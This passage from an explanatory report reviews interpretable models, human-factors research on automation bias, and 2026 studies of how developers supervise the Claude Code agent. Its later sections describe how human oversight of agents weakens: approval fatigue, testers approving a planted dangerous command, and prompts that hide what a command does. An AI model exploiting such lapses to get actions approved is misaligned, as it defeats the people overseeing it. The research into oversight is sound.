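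So a readable model can mislead people about the data. But the example also weakens the case for a trade-off between performance and explainability. A forest that uses a single variable can be drawn as one curve, and it still made fewer errors than the full logistic regression.

The trade-off became familiar through a chart that DARPA, the US military's research agency, included in its 2016 announcement of a programme on explainable AI. The chart showed neural networks as the best performers and the hardest to explain, and decision trees as the worst performers and the easiest to explain. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes a plan to give developers a range of options covering the "performance-versus-explainability trade space".

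Descriptions of the programme also show how easily people conflate autonomy with opacity. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, published a synopsis warning that autonomous systems are on the horizon but that their inability to explain their decisions will limit their effectiveness. David Gunning, who ran the programme, was more precise in TechTalks' *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019). He expected the problem to arise with vehicles whose autonomy came from deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Remote Agent had already flown a spacecraft autonomously twenty years earlier, using models that people could read.

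### Rudin's case against it

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She points out that DARPA's chart had no units on its axes and no data behind it. She also thinks it would be unfair to conclude that interpretable models are inaccurate by comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. Her main argument is that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on well-prepared structured data, where each column has a plain meaning such as age or income.

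Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors and that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. She compares it with three rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data on Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise they predict no arrest. COMPAS and the three rules have similar error rates.

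This is good evidence that the courts gain little accuracy from COMPAS, but it doesn't test whether complicated machine learning beats simple rules. As Rudin acknowledges, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. A 2018 credit-scoring competition is closer to such a test. The organisers told entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it, but one team submitted a readable model instead. Rudin reports that their model performed as well as the opaque ones, and it won a prize.

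She also worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, where different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Because the models were interpretable, her team could use them to find and correct mistakes in the data, which improved the predictions more than changing algorithms did.

Readable models can be expensive to find. CORELS looks for the list of rules *f* that minimises

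(share of training cases that *f* gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in *f*)

where λ is the accuracy someone would give up to have one rule fewer. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list could take longer than anyone has, even for a fairly small dataset. CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most lists without trying them, and it found the best one for the Florida data in under a minute. Choosing variables that mean something to the people who will use the model also takes expert time.

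### Many models, nearly equal

Rudin gives a general reason to expect readable and accurate models to exist. It starts from what Breiman called the Rashomon effect, the fact that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. For a given dataset, the Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within some margin ε of the best:

R(ε) = { f : error(f) ≤ error(best) + ε }

Suppose the company has records of 300 old invoices, twelve of them fraudulent. A rule about changed bank accounts might catch eleven of the twelve, a rule about unfamiliar email addresses might catch a different eleven, and a neural network might catch all twelve. With so few cases, nobody can tell which would do best next year. Rudin argues that finite data often leave a large and varied set of models that perform about equally well, and that such a set probably includes some that simple functions can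 approximate well. If so, at least one model is both accurate and readable.

The argument depends on that "probably", and Rudin presents it as a reason to look for a readable model rather than a proof that one exists. It should work best where the outcome is uncertain and the data limited, as with crime or credit. Where data is plentiful and the right answer is nearly always clear, small differences in performance between models are real, and the set of models that perform almost equally well may be too small to include a readable one.

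Breiman had used the same effect to argue against readable models. If many of them fit equally well, nobody can know which one describes the process that produced the data. The two arguments are compatible, because a person can read the three rules and know exactly why they predict an arrest without learning what causes arrests.

Rudin also rejects the usual alternative of keeping the opaque model and building a second, simpler one to explain it. The second model must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the original, people could use it instead. It may also rely on different information from the original. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores and concluded that they depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. In that case, a simple model that uses race could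 come close to the scores even though COMPAS does not use race.

Her position is harder to defend for images, because a single pixel has no meaning and a rule about three pixels would explain nothing. She describes a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph, such as the head or throat, with typical parts stored from its training images. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. However, the part that measures similarity is still a neural network that nobody can interpret, so people can see which comparisons it made but not why it treated two parts as alike.

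Most current agents use language models, which are even further from her best cases because they work on free text. The evidence from tables of ages and prior offences does not show that a readable model could replace a language model.

### Studies that measured the trade-off

Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, trained five kinds of model on two medical tasks: detecting heart disease from 13 facts about each of 303 patients, and detecting tumours in 3,762 brain scans. The table gives the percentage of cases each model got right.

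| Model | Heart disease | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 63.4 | 44.5 |
| Decision tree | 73.9 | 58.0 |
| Support vector machine | 82.3 | 65.7 |
| Random forest | 77.5 | 66.0 |
| Deep neural network | 84.4 | 89.5 |

On the heart data, only linear regression differed significantly from the rest, which fits Rudin's claim about structured data. On the scans, the network was far ahead, and the gap is large even though part of it may reflect the weakness of the simpler models. Linear regression was right less often than always answering "no tumour", which would have been right for 55% of the scans.

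Herm and colleagues then showed medical students the explanation that each model naturally provides and asked them to rate it on a seven-point scale. They kept 100 responses for the heart task and 101 for the scans. Decision trees and random forests received similar ratings, as did linear regression and support vector machines, although linear regression is supposed to be the easiest to understand. If DARPA's chart were right, the ratings would have fallen steadily as performance rose. For the scans, the network's rating was far from the others because the network came with no explanation. Herm's dissertation describes the pattern as three groups rather than a gradual decline.

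The rating for random forests shows the weakness of this method. Each forest contained 100 trees, more than anyone could follow. As Herm and colleagues suggest, the students probably rated the forest highly because they saw a picture of a tree. They were rating how good an explanation seemed, which may have little to do with whether they understood the model.

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested understanding more directly. They surveyed 168 people who worked in education about models that predict which pupils will fail, and 168 who worked in the property business about models that predict which houses are worth at least $645,000. Each participant used one readable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one random forest. Some saw the forest with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each fact contributed to a particular prediction.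 Participants predicted the model's answer for a new pupil or house, then named the fact that most influenced the model's predictions overall.

Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between readable and opaque models on either task. For predicting the answer, the p-value was 0.296 in both surveys, so the difference they saw could easily have arisen by chance. Participants found the readable models more confusing. With the decision tree, many picked the fact at the top of the diagram as the most important, even though the instructions told them which facts mattered most.

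Whether the opaque models were more accurate depended on the measure. In both surveys, the best opaque model got 89% of cases right and the best readable one 88%. But tax assessors can inspect only a quarter of the houses, so they need to know how many of the houses a model ranks in the top quarter really are expensive. The best opaque model, XGBoost, scored 85% on this measure and the best readable model 78%. For the pupils, the two scored the same.

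Bell and colleagues conclude that opaque models may be both the most accurate and the easiest to explain. The evidence for this combination is thin, because no participant saw XGBoost, the model that performed better, so the study didn't measure whether people could understand it. The forest they did see scored 78% on the top quarter of houses, the same as the decision tree, and 70% for the pupils, the same as linear regression.

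Failing to find a difference also doesn't show that there is none, and the participants' answers had no real consequences for anyone. Still, the result is a useful warning to designers who assume that a readable model is enough, because a supervisor can misread a tree diagram.

### Copying a network into a tree

These studies all concern single predictions, but an agent has to choose a series of actions. Its policy is the rule that determines which action it takes in each situation. Developers often train policies by reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries actions and receives rewards for good results. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes a method, VIPER, for copying such a network's policy into a decision tree.

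The network plays first, and VIPER records each situation and the action the network took. It then trains a tree to predict those actions. A tree trained only on these records would soon play poorly, because its small mistakes would lead to situations the network never reached. So VIPER has the tree play, runs the network on every situation the tree reached, and adds those situations and the network's actions to the records. It trains a new tree on the larger collection, repeats the process many times, and keeps the best tree.

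The tree also has to learn which situations matter. In Pong, it makes no difference which way the paddle moves while the ball is far away, but a wrong move just before the ball arrives loses the point. The network's training provides an estimate of Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*, and of V(s), the reward from following the network's own choice. VIPER gives each situation the weight

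V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

which is how much worse the worst possible action would be than the network's. It then picks training examples in proportion to their weights, so the tree sees critical situations more often and spends few branches on harmless ones. This made the trees about ten times smaller than those from an earlier method, DAGGER, which treats all mistakes alike.

Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on Pong, a simplified version of Pong, and balancing a pole on a moving cart. In all three, the tree had fewer than 1,000 nodes and matched the network's perfect score. This supports an idea they take from earlier work on model compression, that neural networks do well because they are easier to train, not because simpler models couldn't represent the same solution. If that holds for a task, developers may need an opaque model to find a good policy but not to run it.

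The tree also avoids Rudin's objection to second models if it replaces the network, because its branches are then the actual reasons for each move. If the tree were only used to explain the network, it would be wrong wherever the two disagreed.

People can also prove things about how the tree behaves. For the simplified Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent, Bastani and colleagues asked whether a ball starting in the top half of the screen would always return there within 40 steps. Standard software could search all the possible starting positions and speeds for an exception. It found one in which the tree missed the ball, and the researchers fixed this by making the paddle slightly longer.

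### Where the method stops scaling

The tasks were small, and the Pong tree received the ball's position as a number instead of extracting it from the screen image. Bastani and colleagues consider such inputs reasonable for safety-critical systems. But if a neural network has to extract those numbers from a camera image, that part of the system is still opaque.

A tree can also be too big to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can always work out which rules led a VIPER tree to an action, but cannot do a deep tree's computations themselves. In a well-balanced tree with 1,000 nodes, explaining a single move takes only about nine questions, but understanding the whole strategy would mean keeping track of some 500 branches. VIPER's trees may be larger than necessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov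 Decision Processes* (2023) reports that they do not achieve the best possible balance between size and performance.

VIPER also works only when the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as left, right and stay, so it can't be used to set a steering wheel to any angle. Researchers have since adapted the approach to several agents acting together, in *MAVIPER* (2022), and developed other methods that produce short programs or sets of rules. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies* notes that some of these methods learn without copying a network, but that they need either carefully designed building blocks or a language model to explain the result.

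Nobody could copy the whole invoice agent into a tree this way, because there is no fixed list of the emails it might read or the searches it might write. The company could still let a small tree make the final choice between paying, holding and asking the manager. The tree would need only a few facts, such as whether the amount matches the order and whether the bank account is on file, and the manager could read every rule for releasing money. But a language model would still have to get those facts from the documents. If it misread a delivery note for ten chairs as one for a hundred, the tree would follow its rules correctly and pay for ninety chairs that never arrived.

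## What automation does to the people who supervise it

If the agent misreads that delivery note, the accounts manager is the person most likely to catch the error. Whether she does depends on what the agent shows her, but also on whether she is still paying attention after months of good results and still knows the suppliers well enough to notice that an order of a hundred chairs is odd.

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, examined this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before companies had language models. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, the worry is that automation weakens a supervisor's epistemic access and self-control even when her stop button works. If so, greater autonomy could make a system harder to oversee even if its display stays the same, because the supervisor takes in less of what it shows.

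### The ironies of automation

In her classic paper "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, argued that automation removes much of the easy work from an operator's job but leaves the hardest. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, so the operator is left mostly to watch the machine and take over when it can't handle a situation.

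Taking over is difficult for someone who has lost practice. A manager who used to process every invoice knew which suppliers round up their delivery charges and which never change banks. After a year of supervising the agent, she has forgotten some of this, and a new manager never learned it. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more training than before, because they have to be ready for rare but crucial interventions.

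People are also bad at watching for something that rarely happens. Suppose the agent makes one mistake in every thousand payments and the manager approves two hundred a week. She will come across a mistake about once every five weeks, or about once a year if the agent improves tenfold. As the agent gets better, her experience gives her less reason to read the next invoice carefully.

When she does have to step in, she may not know what is going on. Human factors researchers call this knowledge "situation awareness" and usually divide it into noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and anticipating what will happen next. Someone who takes over from the agent halfway through a batch needs to know which invoices it has held and why, which she would already know if she had held them herself.

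The last mechanism is undue trust. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions over other information, even when that information is correct. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not point it out. The manager would make an error of commission if she noticed an unfamiliar account number but approved the payment because the agent recommended it. She would make an error of omission if she overlooked a duplicate invoice because the agent hadn't flagged it.

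In one experiment, pilots received a false automated alert with an instruction to shut down an engine, and all of them did. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would respond to such an alert only by reducing the engine's power to idle. People's accounts of how they would supervise a system are therefore weak evidence of what they will do.

Experiments on remedies have had mixed results. A second crew member in the cockpit did not reduce automation bias. In one experiment, training reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, though another kind of training helped student pilots make fewer errors of omission. Making people accountable for the accuracy of their decisions helped, and people monitored a system more carefully if its reliability varied. A company might get some of the same benefit, without making its agent less reliable, by adding a few test invoices with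 known errors.

Relying on a good system can be rational. If the agent is right 999 times out of 1,000, a manager who always agrees with it will also be right 999 times. But she adds nothing as a supervisor, and the company may be counting on her to catch the one error.

### Which part of the work to automate

Bainbridge treats automation as a whole. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided automation into four stages, which correspond to the steps a person takes to process information.

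| Stage | What the software does | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Information acquisition | Collects and filters information | Opens the invoice, the order and the delivery note |
| 2. Information analysis | Combines it into an assessment | Reports that the amounts match but the account number is new |
| 3. Decision and action selection | Recommends or chooses an action | Decides that the company should pay |
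| 4. Action implementation | Carries the action out | Sends the money |

Each stage can have its own level of automation. At the third stage, for example, software might offer a choice of actions, recommend one, act unless somebody objects, or act without asking. A company could automate the first two stages completely and leave the third to the manager, who would have a lot of help understanding an invoice but would still have to decide what to do about it.

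Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) tested how the level of automation affects people who suddenly have to do without it. Participants solved navigation problems with an expert system, an AI program that follows rules people have written. Its help ranged from none to full automation. When the system failed, people who had relied on it heavily tended to understand the situation less well and take longer to decide. Those who had kept partial control did better.

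Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone making a decision has to work out how the facts bear on it, but can read a decision already made without doing so. If they are right, showing the manager more information can't fully make up for her loss of involvement, because she could have all of it on her screen and still not think it through.

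Experiments on this question have produced conflicting results, and many were small. Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 of them in 2014. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant either a higher level of automation within a stage or automation of a later stage. Because the experiments used different tasks and scores, Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment, first by degree of automation and then by result. They counted two results as tied unless the difference was statistically significant.

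They then calculated how well the two rankings agreed, using Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, this is

τ = (pairs of conditions in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

so it is 1 if more automation always goes with a higher score and −1 if it always goes with a lower one. With three conditions there are three pairs, and if two agree and one doesn't, τ is 1/3. The table gives the averages across experiments.

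| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better results and somewhat less work in normal conditions, but with worse results after the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect. In *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, a talk for NASA, Wickens (2021) compared working automation to a standing tree and failing automation to a falling one.

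The evidence for the benefit is much firmer than the evidence for the harm. The result for situation awareness only just reached statistical significance on a one-tailed test, the more lenient kind. Five of the eleven experiments found a loss of awareness, four found no effect and two found a gain. Ranks also discard the size of each effect, so nobody can tell from these figures whether people took two seconds or two minutes longer after a breakdown.

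Onnasch and colleagues also looked for where on the scale the harm appears. Six of the experiments compared automation that stopped at analysis with automation that went on to select actions. Across these experiments, the average correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. They concluded that the danger comes mainly from moving from the second stage to the third, when people no longer choose what to do. This hypothesis is plausible and fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, but very little data supports it. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and colleagues came up with the comparison after seeing the main results.

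An experiment with simulated weapons gives it some indirect support. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets, and pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when they kept the final decision to fire than under full automation.

If the hypothesis is correct, requiring the manager's approval improves her understanding less than it seems to. In proposal mode, the agent has already moved from the second stage to the third by choosing to pay, and she only agrees or disagrees. The company would keep her more involved by showing her the documents and the new account number, letting her choose between paying and holding, and then showing her the agent's recommendation. Doing this for two hundred invoices would take up most of the time the agent was supposed to save, but the company could do it for a small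 sample or for the unusual ones.

### The dispute over control rooms

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study the control of complex industrial plants, doubt that the lumberjack effect applies to professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 pooled experiments had participants other than students. In one of those four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise.

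These four experiments show little sign of the expected pattern. Airline pilots did better with more automation, but the meta-analysis has no figures for their situation awareness or their performance after a breakdown. Air traffic controllers showed no difference on any measure. More automation worsened military personnel's routine performance in one experiment and made no difference to it in the other, and it did not affect their situation awareness in either.

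Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether a scale of automation describes real work. They cite a report for the US aviation regulator that describes how several airlines trained pilots to use fixed levels of automation and later abandoned the practice. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off separately, and the combinations don't fall into a single order from least to most automated.

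In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed crews carrying out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews ran test procedures either by hand or with one of three degrees of software automation. Situation awareness increased with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Workload did not change significantly, and neither did the crews' performance when something failed.

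Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulation had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant would not close, but the software that supported the crew kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when that software stops or makes a mistake. In the accounts department, the equivalent would be to test the manager with a supplier's faulty invoice, which a working agent can help her spot, and then claim that she could also cope with a faulty agent.

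Wickens and colleagues also objected to the measure of situation awareness. Operators were asked how important various readings were at a given moment, but a person can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The experiment had no measure of routine performance for comparison, and eight crews in each condition might have been too few to detect a real effect. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop as automation increased, and Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed these ratings too quickly.

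Jamieson and Skraaning replied to the critique in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They said it had misrepresented them on one point. They also responded to its other points and kept their sceptical conclusion.

Wickens and colleagues seem to be right about the valve. A table in Jamieson and Skraaning's earlier article lists the performance result from what appears to be the same experiment under routine performance, which is where it belongs if the software never failed. The experiment is good evidence that working software can help licensed crews deal with trouble in the plant without weakening their sense of what is important, but it provides little evidence about crews whose software goes wrong.

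The meta-analysis is still an unreliable guide to professional work, because it mostly describes students who had practised an unfamiliar task for a short time. Years of experience might protect an operator, who would know how the plant behaves with and without the software. Experience might also make things worse, since she would have seen the software work correctly thousands of times. Wickens and colleagues accept that the evidence from complex settings is ambiguous.

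The evidence from the two sides also doesn't cover the case that would matter most to an accounts manager, in which an agent pays the wrong account and nothing appears to be wrong. In the pooled experiments, systems that failed after a period of reliable service generally broke down completely, which people could hardly miss. Testing the accounts manager's case would require experienced staff who had relied on a system for months, and a system that then made a mistake without any outward sign.

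Research on driving suggests one reason the results differ between settings. According to *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of experiments, drivers' situation awareness gets worse under automation if they turn to other tasks. A driver with adaptive cruise control, which manages only speed and distance, still has to watch the road, while the driver of a highly automated car can look elsewhere. A crew running a procedure in a simulator has little else to do, but the accounts manager has a full day's other work, and the company probably bought the agent to give her time for it.

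### Showing the plan, the reasons and the uncertainty

Better displays might keep supervisors informed without giving them back the work. One influential approach, the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, divides what an agent can show into its plans, its reasons, and the results it expects, along with its uncertainty about them. These three categories follow the three parts of situation awareness.

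Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested these additions on people who commanded a group of uncrewed vehicles through a computer. For each mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a second-choice plan. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions, one at each level of transparency, with a fuller display at each higher level. In every block, the agent was wrong on three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intentions.

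Participants performed better with fuller displays, trusted the agent more and found it easier to use. Neither their workload nor their response time increased. Mercado and colleagues had reason to expect a worse result, because earlier experiments had found that transparency improved performance but increased workload and slowed responses.

Higher trust is an improvement only if people trust the agent more when it is right and less when it is wrong, which matters especially when the agent is wrong so often. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2016), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency*, report that greater transparency helped participants adjust their trust in this way and improved the joint performance of person and agent.

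The value of showing uncertainty is less clear. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of a similar interface, people seemed to find the display less usable when it included uncertainty, but they performed better and relied more on its key parts. A designer who followed only users' preferences might therefore leave out information that helps them. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) found that adding uncertainty did not increase trust further, and that transparency can help without increasing workload.

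These experiments are encouraging about people who are already paying attention. The agent made mistakes on three missions out of eight, so participants had good reason to read its explanations. The manager of an agent that makes one mistake in a thousand payments has much less reason, and the experiments did not test whether she would still read the explanations in the fifth week.

### When more explanation makes supervision worse

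An experiment for the US Army had the opposite result. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) asked 24 Army aviators to handle four simulated flight tasks at once. A program estimated each aviator's workload, and tasks passed to the automation or back accordingly. In only some sessions, the display showed what the automation was doing and why. Handovers were either voluntary, requiring the aviator's agreement, or forced.

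Compared with the opaque display, the fuller display increased the aviators' workload and made them worse at multitasking, monitoring the system, understanding the situation and anticipating what would come next. Explanations alone did not significantly increase their trust. Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the extra information by default and letting aviators call it up when they want it.

The most likely reason the results differ from those for the uncrewed vehicles is that people were doing a different kind of work. Mercado's participants had to choose between plans, and the agent's reasons were directly relevant to that choice. The aviators had four tasks to keep up with, and an explanation of why the automation had taken one over gave them something else to read. The result shows that extra information can reduce how much people understand, but with only 24 participants and an artificial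 set of tasks, it is not a general case against explanations.

How tasks were handed over affected the aviators' understanding even more than the display did. They understood the situation better when they had agreed to the handover, which again fits the idea that people understand more of what they have actively chosen. So the loss of understanding may depend partly on who decides how autonomous a system is at a given moment, not just on how autonomous it is.

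Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, offer a theory of when explanations become too much. They had no participants, and their results come from equations and computer simulations. They use "autonomy" for a user's sense of being in control, which they write as A, and suppose that it changes at an average rate of

μ(I) = μ₀ − βI − γI²

where I is the amount of information the user receives. The first term is the rate at which the sense of control grows without any explanation. The second is the mental cost of taking information in, and the third makes that cost rise faster and faster as information accumulates. After a time t, the average sense of control is A₀e^(μt), where A₀ is its starting value.

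The user's sense of control starts to shrink once the amount of information, I, passes the level at which μ is zero. With invented values of 0.10 for μ₀ and 0.05 for both β and γ, that level is one unit. With two units, μ is −0.20 per minute, so the user's average sense of control falls to 37% of its starting value in five minutes. If it falls below a certain limit, which is lower for people with more working memory, the user gives up on the system. Margondai and Mouloua conclude that software should provide information when the user has spare capacity and withhold it when the user is tired or overloaded.

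The advice is sensible, but the simulations aren't evidence for it, because the harm from too much information is built into the equation. A separate equation has a similar assumption built in, that decisions improve with information up to a point and then get worse. The theory's main contribution is its testable predictions, such as that people with less working memory will abandon a heavily explained system sooner.

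As evidence of the problem, Margondai and Mouloua cite an experiment by Wanner, Herm and others. Physicians scored 55% with explanations of how a model works overall, which took a lot of mental effort, and 81% to 87% with explanations of a single prediction. The relevance of the information may matter more than the amount, since a physician treating a patient needs to know why the model reached its answer for that patient.

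Explanations can also mislead people without overloading them. Some participants in Bell and colleagues' survey misread a complete and accurate decision tree. In one experiment on automation bias, more detail on the screen made people less cautious about accepting advice, but in another, people adjusted their reliance sensibly once they knew how a system reasoned. According to work that Margondai and Mouloua cite, people are also less likely to anchor on advice that arrives after they have made their own assessment.

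The most useful explanation for the suspicious invoice would probably be very short. The manager needs to see that the account number differs from the one on file before she sees that the agent recommends payment. A page on how the agent matched the supplier, order and delivery would make her more likely to miss the mismatched account number, even though the page would be accurate and well reasoned.

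## How people supervise AI agents at work

Most of the people in these experiments supervised a system for a short time under a researcher's rules. People who use an agent at work decide for themselves how closely to watch it, and may watch it more or less closely after a month. Software developers adopted agents first, so nearly all the evidence about these decisions comes from them. The largest study comes from a company that sells a coding agent.

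### Longer runs and fewer approvals

Anthropic's February 2026 study follows whole sessions in Claude Code. It also samples nearly a million tool calls from the company's API, the service that other companies use to build products on its models, but Anthropic couldn't tell which of these calls belonged together. A Claude model made the judgements, such as how complex a task was. Privacy rules kept staff from reading the underlying data, so they could only partly check those judgements.

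To measure how long the agent works alone, Anthropic timed each turn, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. It rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which Anthropic takes as a sign that better models were not the only cause.

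After mid-January, the longest turns got somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this happened because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned to tightly defined work after a holiday of hobby projects. If the hobby projects mattered, they probably also explain part of the earlier rise, which peaked just after the holidays. The rise reflects a few ambitious runs, not typical use. Turn length is also a poor measure of supervision, since a user might watch a 45-minute run closely or leave it unattended.

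In Anthropic's study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But Anthropic counted only people who signed up after 19 September, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have disliked approval prompts from the start. To show that experience makes users more willing to let Claude Code act without approval, Anthropic would need to compare the same users' early and late sessions.

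Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask questions more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of cases it stopped to offer a choice between approaches, which was its most common reason. Dykstra's point that software tends not to signal doubt therefore applies less to an agent trained to ask, though Anthropic concedes that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

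Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. A better agent needs less correction, so the drop is good news if staff were watching as carefully as before, but the figures don't measure that.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in these findings and in the study's closing advice that policymakers not require people to approve every action.

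### Less supervision or a different kind?

Anthropic thinks that experienced users now let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step. But they may simply be supervising less. Either explanation would account for the increase in automatic approval, so the evidence for Anthropic's explanation is mostly that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often.

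Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, users interrupted 32% of the time to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14% because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

The rate can also rise without anyone becoming more watchful. Suppose that a share *w* of turns go wrong, and that users interrupt a share *c* of those turns and a share *f* of the turns that are going well. Then

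interruption rate = *w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × *f*

In an invented example, 10% of an agent's turns go wrong, and users stop 32% of those turns and 2% of the others, so they interrupt 5% of all turns. If users become more vigilant and stop 72% of the bad turns, the interruption rate rises to 9%, and the share of all turns that go wrong without being stopped falls from 6.8% to 2.8%. The interruption rate also rises to 9% if users take on harder work, so that 25% of turns go wrong, and stop only 30% of the bad ones. In that case, the share of all turns that go wrong without being stopped rises to 17.5%. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that experienced users may be doing harder tasks.

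An interruption also covers much more work than an approval does. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports that each user prompt leads to about ten actions on average. At that rate, interrupting 9% of turns works out to about one interruption every 110 actions. The 9% is an average over all sessions, so the people who interrupt may not be those who have switched approval off.

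To tell the two readings apart, researchers would need to estimate *c*, the share of bad turns that users stop. They could plant harmless errors in runs with automatic approval and record how many users intervened, and how soon. Less directly, they could compare interruptions per action in sessions with and without automatic approval, follow the same users over time, or check whether users had the agent's window open. They could also compare tasks of similar difficulty by counting the errors discovered only after a user had accepted the work. If people are just supervising less, *c* should fall with experience and more errors should be discovered late.

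The API data fits either reading. People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps. It also warns that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before they release it. The accounts manager can't test a payment first, and may not learn that it went to the wrong account until the supplier complains.

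### Approval fatigue

How much oversight users lose by turning off approval prompts depends on how well the prompts worked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who have clicked "approve" many times stop paying close attention to the requests.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment on whether people refuse dangerous commands when an AI agent asks for permission. A research firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more other prompts.

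The result suggests that approving each step protects people much less than it seems to. But the testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them careless. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Unless the command's position was random, those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Anthropic also published the experiment to promote "auto mode", which replaces most prompts with an automated check. It therefore had a reason to want manual approval to look bad, and an independent group should repeat the experiment.

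Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of the commands are probably harmless, so even an attentive person would approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. A rejection may only be a request for changes, but the higher rate suggests that people engage more when they can still influence the approach. Users start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks turned off.

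Even an alert user may be unable to judge an approval prompt. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which is less informative than the other designs the paper reviewed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup file. The request looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run.

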